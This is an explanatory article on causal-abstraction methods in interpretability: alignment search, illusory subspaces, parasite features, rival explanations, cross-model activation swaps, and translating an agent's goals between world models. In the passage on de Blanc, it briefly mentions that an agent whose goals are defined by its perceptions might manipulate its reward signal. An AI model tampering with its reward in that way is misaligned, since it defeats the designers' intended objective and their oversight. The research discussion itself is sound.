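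The layer has 3,072 feed-forward units but turns their activations into only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions are disconnected, meaning that changes along them don't affect the layer's output. The researchers could therefore split the direction into a connected and a disconnected part. Every direction in the residual stream affects something later in the model, so for the residual stream they counted a direction as connected if it affects the three heads that copy the name.

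| What they swapped | Drop in preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All the feed-forward units | −8% | 0% |
| The direction in those units | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part alone | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part alone | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The preference is the logarithm of the odds of the right name against the wrong one. It averages about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1, and a drop of more than 100% means the model tends to favour the wrong name. In the feed-forward units, removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminates most of the effect, and swapping every unit has no such effect. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. The direction in the residual stream doesn't have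 these problems.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling such directions illusions. The output of the tiny network can also be written as (h₁ + h₂) − (h₁ − h₂) + h₃. On ordinary inputs all three terms equal x, so the network computes x − x + x, and h₁ + h₂ is as good a copy of x as h₃ is. Makelov and colleagues agree that the distinction is artificial in this network, but argue that in a real model the corresponding change of coordinates would have to mix activations from different components.

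Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test, because h₃ itself fails it. The direction of h₃ is (0, 0, 1), and its connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along that part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, but only because the part is used at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as a swap along a direction requires, the output is 5 again. Rescaling therefore removes the discrepancy, although Wu and colleagues state that it would make it larger. The supposedly illusory direction also gives 5, because its connected part points the same way as that of h₃, so the test can't be used to distinguish the two directions in this network.

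They object to the evidence from GPT-2 because the direction flipped only 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% right, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They add that the other measure can exaggerate effects, since it counts a change in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 as a drop of about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often carry the same signal, so one that removes half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. A drop of 46.7% from the average preference would reduce odds of 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1.

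In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues changed GPT-2 XL's answer for the location of the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. The objection is stronger here because each direction only had to make the model return the source's answer for the single pair of facts it was trained on. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on others. The experiment with names already did this, testing on new names, objects and sentence patterns.

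The two groups agree on the main measurements, since Wu and colleagues obtained an IIA of 4% in the feed-forward units and 70% in the residual stream. They disagree about what a successful swap is evidence for. The direction in the feed-forward units gives some control over the model, but swapping all of those units has no such effect. That control is therefore poor evidence that the units pass on the order of the names in an ordinary run.

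### Activations outside the normal range

No input to the tiny network produces the activations 3, 2, 1. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions often create activations outside a network's normal range. For example, suppose the activations for one kind of input fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Some swap will do this for nearly every shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes. The researchers also tested three common methods, including Boundless DAS, and in each case the activations after intervention differed from ordinary ones by more than ordinary samples differed from each other.

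This is harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore the difference, but harmful if the intervention works through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. In one of their examples, a network has three hidden units and assigns an input to class A if any of them is active. Inputs in class A activate unit 1 or unit 2, and inputs in class B activate none. Adding the average difference between the classes to an input in class B moves it to class A. This seems to confirm that the difference represents the class, even though for one of the two inputs in class B the intervention works by activating unit 3, which no ordinary input does.

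Such an intervention can have side effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a class C, which the network outputs when unit 3 and a signal from the context are together large enough. The signal has to exceed 1.25 on ordinary inputs, but 0.75 is enough after the intervention. A test with a signal of 0.5 therefore shows only the switch to class A, while a signal of 1 produces class C.

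Adding a penalty to the search for an alignment can reduce the problem. The penalty pulls the activations after a swap towards the average of ordinary activations for which the algorithm's variables have the same values. In the price task with Alpaca, a small penalty brought the activations closer to the normal range without lowering IIA. In a simulation with ten classes, training on the penalty alone reduced the Kantorovich distance between swapped and ordinary activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA stayed above 0.99. Alignments with smaller distances also worked better on classes they had not been trained on, but a small distance still does not rule out a hidden pathway.

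### Parasite features

A map can also connect two directions that the network uses for separate purposes. *Parasite Features* defines a discriminative direction as one along which a gap separates two kinds of input. A steering direction is one along which a large enough push determines the output. A parasite feature turns differences along a discriminative direction into pushes along a steering direction, although the network itself does not connect the two.

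The paper's clearest example uses an invented grammar rule in which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". In English, both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" take "is". Language models don't follow the invented rule, but the researchers found a subspace of Pythia-1B in which swapping the subject's gender switched the verb between "is" and "are".

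They prove that an invertible linear map can do this if the activations are separated well enough. The map multiplies the difference in gender between source and base, and adds the result along the steering direction. The multiplier must be large enough that swapping between genders always changes the verb, but small enough that swapping within a gender never does. Such a multiplier exists if each gender's activations are close together compared with the gap between the genders, and if all activations are some distance from the point where the verb changes.

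For example, suppose masculine subjects lie between −1.1 and −0.9 on the discriminative direction, and feminine subjects between 0.9 and 1.1. On the steering direction, all of them lie between −3 and −2, and the verb is singular up to −1 and plural above 1. With a multiplier of 3, a feminine source moves a masculine base up by at least 3 × 1.8 = 5.4, which takes it to 2.4 or more. A source of the same gender moves it by at most 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, which leaves it at −1.4 or less. Any multiplier between about 2.2 and 5 works.

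The theorem's conclusion that the network implements the algorithm holds only if the network already gives the algorithm's answers when nobody intervenes. The network does not meet this condition in the gender task, because a swap between two feminine subjects leaves the verb at "is", where the invented rule requires "are". The researchers therefore trained the map to leave the output unchanged for pairs of the same gender.

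A rotation can't enlarge differences, so the paper's theorem for rotations requires a much wider gap. In the example above, each gender would have to lie more than 4 from the midpoint instead of 0.9. The main experiments used a slightly more flexible map, a rotation followed by a linear transformation of two coordinates, but rotations alone also had some success. In GPT-2 Medium, the best rotation raised the odds of the verb form that the rule predicts about 13-fold, and the best flexible map raised them about 12-fold. In Qwen2-1.5B, the increases were about 8-fold and 17-fold, respectively.

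### The disputed carry variable

Nobody would propose the gender rule as an explanation, but a parasite feature can also look plausible. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark suggests that a model adding two-digit numbers might store whether to carry a one. If we take that variable from 18 + 11, which has no carry, and put it into 27 + 64, the answer should fall from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find the variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but the more flexible map found a subspace in layer 20 where such swaps worked.

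To see what the subspace does, the researchers moved activations to points throughout its two dimensions. Sums with and without a carry formed separate clusters, but both clusters lay in a region where the answer didn't change. Moving a sum's activation into the other cluster therefore had no effect, just as swapping both h₁ and h₂ has no effect in the tiny network. The answer changed by 10 only at points outside that region. In the same test on grammatical number, which Pythia-1B does use to choose verbs, each cluster lay in the region that produces the matching verb.

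They also removed the subspace from Llama's activations, and the model's accuracy on two-digit addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces left it at 99.12% on average over ten trials. The subspace is sufficient for changing the answer, but the model hardly needs it for adding. The paper notes that language models can compensate for missing components, so a small drop doesn't fully establish that the subspace is unused. It may also play a small part, since the drop of 0.3 percentage points exceeds the ±0.13 variation among the random trials.

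Finally, the researchers trained the map to make the carry change the answer by each number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. No sensible method of addition has such a variable, but the swaps worked at least 96.6% of the time for every number. Success with 10 is therefore weak evidence for a carry variable. Together, these results make it unlikely that Llama adds by using this subspace. Llama could still have a carry variable that it represents non-linearly or somewhere else.

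### Many perfect explanations of one network

A search can also find several explanations that pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has only two hidden layers of three units each, so they could check almost every explanation of a given type.

They searched in two ways, one of which started with the network. They ran every possible sub-network alone and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each unit in these sub-networks as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistently with the units that feed into it. They found 45,543 such readings, an average of 535.8 per sub-network.

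The other search started with algorithms. XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a", and the researchers counted 56 formulas of limited depth that compute it. They tried to match the intermediate variables of two algorithms to groups of units and found 159 matches with an IIA of 1, including some for each algorithm. These matches used the network's own units without rotation, so restricting the alignment map would not have excluded them.

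Not all of these explanations conflict, because a network can compute the same quantity in two places, and two matches may each describe one of them correctly. XOR also has only four distinct inputs, apart from added noise, so an algorithm has few cases to get right. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started with the network, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and their units.

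Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations per task as they trained a network on more logic gates at once, up to four. Further gates made no clear difference. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 sub-networks in its last few layers alone that reproduced those layers' output.

They considered choosing the simplest explanation, but simplicity did not narrow the candidates to one. They also doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an entirely different algorithm. Predicting or controlling the network may not require a unique explanation, but finding out which intermediate results the network computes does, at least when the candidates contradict each other.

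### Checks beyond a high score

The available checks detect different failures.

| Check | Subspace illusion | Parasite feature | Rival algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole component or subspace | Yes | Often | No |
| Compare with ordinary activations | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Map the intervention landscape | Yes | Yes | No |
| Remove the subspace | Usually | Usually | No |
| Run a control task | Shows that the search is too flexible | Shows that the search is too flexible | No |
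| Test on held-out inputs | Only if the map memorised examples | Only if the map memorised examples | Sometimes |
| Compare the algorithms directly | No | No | If they disagree about a possible intervention |

Swapping a whole component takes the least work of these checks. It should also expose the error in the gender example, because the activations for "woman" are singular too. It is less useful for the carry, because swapping all the activations at the last token would also bring over the source's digits. Mapping the landscape avoids this by moving activations only within the proposed subspace, but it becomes hard to carry out and interpret when the subspace has many dimensions.

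Comparing swapped activations with ordinary ones can miss a parasite feature, because the model may use the steering direction for other inputs. A swap can then produce activations that are normal in general but not for the input being tested. For example, sentences with plural subjects regularly push activations towards "are".

Removing a subspace can cause false alarms, because if the model compensates for the loss, a useful subspace looks useless. The check also requires a task that the model can do, so it can't be used on the gender example.

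Control tasks test the search rather than a particular explanation. Examples include the changes of 1 to 9 in the addition task and random weights in GPT-2's feed-forward layer. If the search succeeds on control tasks, a high score elsewhere is not enough evidence for an explanation, although the explanation could still be true.

Testing on held-out inputs is a good way to expose memorisation, such as a direction that works for only one pair of facts. But it would not have exposed the direction in GPT-2's feed-forward units, which worked with new names. It also failed to expose another parasite feature in *Parasite Features*, where the subject of a review (food or entertainment) controlled whether Llama judged the review positive or negative. On words that were not in the training data, swaps between the two subjects multiplied the probability of the intended judgement, relative to the opposite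 judgement, by about 37.

Researchers can choose between rival algorithms by finding interventions for which the algorithms predict different results. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) automate this in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*. Their method starts with a list of candidate models and picks an intervention for which their predictions differ. It performs the intervention on the real system, discards the candidates that predicted the wrong result, and repeats this until no allowed intervention, up to a chosen cost, separates those that remain. If the true model was on the list, all the remaining candidates then correctly predict the result of every such intervention.

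They tested this on networks that process images of three coloured digits. In the training images, ink colour correlated with the digit's size, so a network could rely on either shape or colour. The networks made no errors on held-out images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited single digits, the networks' outputs differed from shape-based labels 26% of the time. The method needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to determine which feature a network was using.

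This works only when the candidates disagree about something testable. If two algorithms for XOR both have an IIA of 1 on every possible swap, more swaps of the same kind cannot decide between them. When their scores differ, the difference may be due to chance. Asiaee found no statistical support for some apparent differences between methods and recommended paired comparisons.

The list of candidates may also lack the true model. Khanzadeh and colleagues studied networks that bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on. The method could then stop and certify candidates that were wrong about interventions on that unit. Twenty extra randomly chosen interventions exposed 69% of these false certificates.

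## Mapping one agent's model onto another's

The tests so far compare a network with an algorithm that somebody wrote down. The same definitions apply when both systems are learned, such as two trained networks or one agent's old and new models of the world.

### How two models can be related

Suppose one agent learns to keep time with a 24-hour clock and another with a 12-hour clock that also records "a.m." or "p.m." The clocks convert into each other without loss, so each is an abstraction of the other. But the commuting condition doesn't determine which map between them is right. Adding five hours, or any other whole number of hours, before converting also satisfies it, so there are 24 maps to choose from.

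Suppose one agent keeps only the hour's remainder after division by 8, and another keeps only its remainder after division by 12. Neither clock is an abstraction of the other, but both determine the remainder after division by 4, so they share a coarser description, a four-state clock.

A third agent keeps the hour's remainder after division by 3. This clock and the 8-hour clock both describe the 24-hour clock correctly, but the only description they share has a single state. The hours 7, 15 and 23 look the same on the 8-hour clock, and their remainders after division by 3 are 1, 0 and 2, so we can't infer anything about one clock's reading from the other's.

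Agents that make identical predictions may still lack a map between their internal variables. One agent might attribute a random bit to a single coin toss, while another attributes it to whether two tosses match. The first of those two tosses has no counterpart in the other agent's model. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove conditions under which an agent can guarantee that its hidden variables are a function of another agent's, given that the two agree on what they will observe. They also show that no weaker conditions give this guarantee without further assumptions, and that small violations of the conditions weaken it only to a limited extent.

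### Swapping values between two networks

To test whether two trained networks use the same internal value, we can copy it from one into the other. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, extends distributed alignment search (DAS) for this purpose. The method learns one rotation for each network, so that chosen coordinates of the two rotated vectors become interchangeable. If h₁ comes from the receiving network and h₂ from the sending one, the new activation vector is

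h = Q₁⁻¹((I − D)Q₁h₁ + DQ₂h₂),

where Q₁ and Q₂ are the rotations, each with a scaling factor, I leaves a vector unchanged, and D keeps the coordinates to be swapped and sets the others to zero.

For example, the small network stores its two inputs rotated by 20 degrees and outputs 1 only when both are 1. If a second network stores its inputs unrotated, we can run the first on (1, 0) and the second on (1, 1), then copy x₂ from the second to the first. The swap works as in DAS, except that the second network's activations need no rotation. The first network then outputs 1.

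Grant trained small networks to count. In the main task, a network reads between 1 and 20 object tokens, then a signal, and must produce the same number of response tokens and stop. If one network has read five objects and another has read two, copying the count from the first to the second should make the second produce five response tokens. Grant trained the rotations on swaps in both directions and on swaps within each network, and reported the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for the worst direction.

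Recurrent networks that differed only in their random starting weights passed this test, and as few as four of their 128 dimensions could carry the information. An older method, model stitching, appeared to need only two. It replaces the receiving network's whole activation vector with a transformed version of the sender's, so it only has to find one workable vector for each behaviour. Grant shows that stitching can also rely on directions that the sending network doesn't use, so a successful stitch is weaker evidence that two networks work alike.

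Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was low between recurrent networks and transformers. The transformers recompute the count from earlier tokens at every step, so changing a stored count has little effect on later steps. Two standard measures suggested more similarity, but they only correlate activations and could not reveal this difference.

The task also affected how networks represented numbers. Some networks had to respond with the count's remainder after division by 4, or with the count rounded to a multiple of 3. DAS found a count variable in these networks too, but swaps with networks from the main task worked less well. Other networks did chains of additions and subtractions. The count from the main task could be exchanged with the number of operations left, but less successfully with the running total, even when Grant restricted both to 1 to 10.

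Grant also fine-tuned copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on either toxic or non-toxic text. Exchanging activations worked better between two toxic models than between a toxic and a non-toxic one. For non-toxic models, results did not differ significantly between the two kinds of partner, so a poor match with a known non-toxic model would be weak evidence that a new model is toxic.

Swapping activations between separately trained language models has had mixed results. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, trained networks to translate one model's activations into another's. For three pairs of models, a question's translated activations were closest to the correct question, out of 20, in 45% to 50% of cases, compared with 5% by chance. Cárdenas Piepereit then inserted the translated activations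 into the receiving model as it generated text, and checked whether the text resembled the original question. For one pair, it did in 7 of 30 trials, compared with none when the activations came from the wrong question. For the other two pairs, it never did.

Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, found an even wider gap between similarity and usefulness. They learned a linear map from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to one with 410 million. The translated vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the larger model's own, where 1 means the same direction. They then inserted the translated vectors into the larger model while it answered questions that required several steps of reasoning.

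| What the larger model received | Answers containing the right word or phrase |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% |
| Text written by the smaller model | 8.3% |
| A small addition of translated activations | 9.3% |
| Translated activations in place of its own | 0.3% |
| The same, rescaled to normal length | 0.8% |
| Its own activations, reinserted | 8.8% |

The gain from the small addition could be due to chance. Since text from the smaller model didn't help either, there may have been little useful information to transmit. But the replacements clearly did harm, and rescaling them barely helped. The cosine similarity may also make the map look better than it is. Cárdenas Piepereit found that averaged activations in some models had a cosine similarity near 1 even for random pairs of words, because one early token dominated the average.

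Another approach is to set a shared format before training. In *Neural Interoperability Protocols* (2026), one network encodes four facts as a 4-by-16 array of numbers, and a separately trained network uses the array to answer a question that the first network wasn't given. The experiments covered 30 original networks and 30 trained later, with no adjustment for particular pairs. This success doesn't show that networks would arrive at a common format by themselves.

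### Comparing interpretations nobody has written down

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes a way to test whether two networks implement the same algorithm without knowing what the algorithm is. It defines two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Otherwise, the distance between the interpretations is the greatest distance from any implementation of either one to the nearest implementation of the other.

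This definition needs a fixed level of detail and a restricted class of maps. Otherwise, as the paper proves, any two networks with the same outputs share a trivial description containing only the input and output. Both networks are also abstractions of a third network that runs them side by side and averages their answers. The single-state clock and the full 24-hour clock are the corresponding extremes in the clock example.

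Nobody can list every implementation, so the researchers use a sample:

1. Make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task.
2. Measure how well a linear map can translate the activations of one network into those of another, in both directions.
3. Check whether the first network is at least as close to its own variant as to the second network, and score 1 if so and 0 if not. Do the same starting from the second network.
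4. Repeat for n rounds, add up the scores to get s, and calculate the congruity, 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the networks share an interpretation, a network's own variant should be closer in only about half of the comparisons. In 100 rounds (200 comparisons), s would be about 100 and the congruity about 1. The congruity is 0.5 if a network's own variant is closer in 150 of the comparisons, and 0 if it is closer in all 200.

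The researchers tested this on a task with known algorithms, deciding whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote four algorithms that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by comparing or counting, then made 100 transformers of varying sizes for each algorithm. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and duplicate-finding algorithms, so the measure also reflected broader similarities.

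They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to". Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between them. Earlier studies had traced the models' computations by hand and found the same division. If the method is right, someone could interpret the 160-million-parameter Pythia model on this task and apply the result to the 2.8-billion-parameter one. However, models in a family also share training data and design, which could make their activations similar for other reasons. The test with six algorithms is stronger evidence because the researchers controlled which algorithm each network used.

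The paper also proves bounds that relate similar activations to equivalent interpretations. Two interpretations cannot be nearly equivalent if the activations differ greatly, after allowing for differences in output and for how well the activations summarise the computation. Similar activations guarantee near-equivalence only if all the implementations of each interpretation are much alike.

### Goals defined over an old model

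An agent that replaces its own model also needs a map between the old model and the new one, because its goals may refer to things that the new model doesn't contain. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the motion of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, it has to work out what its goal now means.

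One way to avoid the problem is to define goals in terms of what the agent perceives, since its sensors stay the same. De Blanc rejects this because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes the designers want, and the agent might manipulate the signal. He proposes instead that programmers assign values to states in a model they understand, and that a general procedure translate those values to other models.

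His procedure covers models with finitely many hidden states, in which actions change the state and the state determines the probabilities of sensor readings. It searches for a map φ from new states to old ones. Each new state then gets the value of the old state it maps to, or an average if φ spreads it over several. The map must depend only on the structure of the models, and it should be close to one-to-one when the models are nearly identical.

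To find φ, de Blanc also introduces a map ψ from old states to new ones. Let T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ contain the probabilities of moving between states after action x in the old and new models, and let A₀ and A₁ contain the probabilities of sensor readings. The procedure chooses φ and ψ to minimise

Σ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ), summing over actions x.

The first term tests whether the agent can predict what happens in the new model by translating to the old one, acting there and translating back. The second does the reverse, and the last two compare sensor readings. The formula above omits an extra map that the paper prints in each sensor term, because including it gives the matrices the wrong sizes and the paper's text describes the version without it. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. If the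 true outcome is certain and the approximation gives it probability q, the divergence is −ln q.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right and can sense either end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. Exact bisimulation provides no map between the two models, because the distances from any square to the two ends add up to three moves in the old model and four in the new one.

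De Blanc's search ran ten times from random starting points and found several local optima, which are maps that no small change improves. In the best one, each new end maps to the corresponding old end, the new second square to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. The new middle square maps to the old second square with probability 0.503 and to the old third with probability 0.496. The new right-hand end therefore has value 1 and every other new square has value 0, as one would hope.

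The map is less accurate at the middle square. Moving right from there leads to the fourth square, but the route through the old model gives this a probability of only 0.36, a penalty of about 1.02, and gives the right-hand end a probability of 0.50. De Blanc observes that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. This holds for the old model's squares, but the new model's middle square returns to itself only 28% of the time.

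The procedure is also stricter than bisimulation. A 24-hour clock that shows only 12-hour dial readings is bisimilar to a 12-hour clock. But translating hour 3 to the dial, advancing the dial one hour and translating back gives hour 4 or hour 16, each with probability 1/2 at best. With the dial readings as the map, the total penalty over the 24 hours is at least 24 ln 2, or about 16.6. De Blanc's measure therefore uses bisimulation's idea of mutual simulation, but its ideal is a one-to-one match between states.

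When two maps fit equally well, the choice between them can change the agent's goal. Reflecting both corridors leaves the total penalty the same, so a map that sends the middle square to the old second square fits as well as its mirror image, which sends the middle square to the old third square. The choice doesn't matter if the agent wants to reach the right-hand end. But if it wanted to stand on the old third square, the middle square would be worth 0 under the first map and 1 under its mirror image. Under de Blanc's best map, it would be worth 0.496.

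The problem is worse in a ring of four rooms that look identical, where the agent can move clockwise or anticlockwise. If the new model only renames the rooms, four maps fit perfectly, one for each rotation. The goal "be in room 1" can be translated to any of the four rooms, depending on where the search starts. Averaging the maps would give every room a value of 1/4 and leave the agent with no preference. Knowing the agent's current room in both models would single out the correct map, but the procedure uses only transitions and sensor readings.

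De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. He leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors change or when the models use time steps of different lengths.

### Maps scored by reward

Choosing between maps is easier when the new environment has its own reward. In policy transfer, an agent uses a state map to apply a policy from one MDP in another, and we can score the map by the reward the agent earns there. De Blanc's agent can't use this test because its rewards in the new model depend on the map. For example, a map that sent every new state to the old goal would give the agent maximum reward whatever it did.

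Suppose an agent in a corridor gets a reward of 0.95 for reaching the left end and 1 for reaching the right end. Reaching either end finishes the episode, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. With four squares, the best policy goes left from the second square, since 0.95 is more than 0.9 × 1, and right from the third. We transfer this policy to a corridor with five squares and start the agent in the middle.

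| Map for the middle square | Transferred action | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Old second square | Left | 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 |
| Old third square | Right | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Either, with equal probability | Left or right | about 0.878 |

So reward distinguishes two maps that de Blanc's measure ranks equally. It can also reveal a mistake in how the map handles actions. If the new corridor's controls are reversed and the map doesn't translate them, the agent moves back and forth between the middle and a neighbouring square and earns nothing. An MDP homomorphism avoids this by mapping actions too.

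But a high score supports a map only for the task that produced it. If only the right-hand end gave a reward, the policy would be to go right from every square, so even a map that scrambled the squares would get the maximum score.

When errors in a map are measurable, we can bound their effect before running the policy. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on environments that share hidden states but look different, prove that the value of a policy in the original environment and in a learned model of it differs by at most

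(J_R + γLJ_D)/(1 − γ).

Here J_R is the largest error in reward, J_D is the largest Kantorovich distance between the predicted and actual next representations, and L limits how fast values change with the representation. With γ = 0.9, L = 10 and both errors at 0.01, the bound is 1. For comparison, values can be as high as 10 if rewards are between 0 and 1. They also prove that, under certain assumptions about the environments' causal structure, one abstraction works in all of them. It keeps the variables that affect the reward directly or through later states.

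Walsh and colleagues transfer the grouping of states and let the agent find a new policy. Their algorithm solves a sample of related tasks, groups the states in each, and keeps every feature that matters in at least one. In their grid example, 100 colours and 100 counter values would give 10,000 states for every position. A grouping that preserves optimal Q-values reduces these to 100, and one that preserves only the optimal action and its value reduces them to one. If the sample of tasks is large enough, planning with either grouping is still optimal in a new task. With a small sample or an unusual new task, the grouping may omit a feature that the agent needs.
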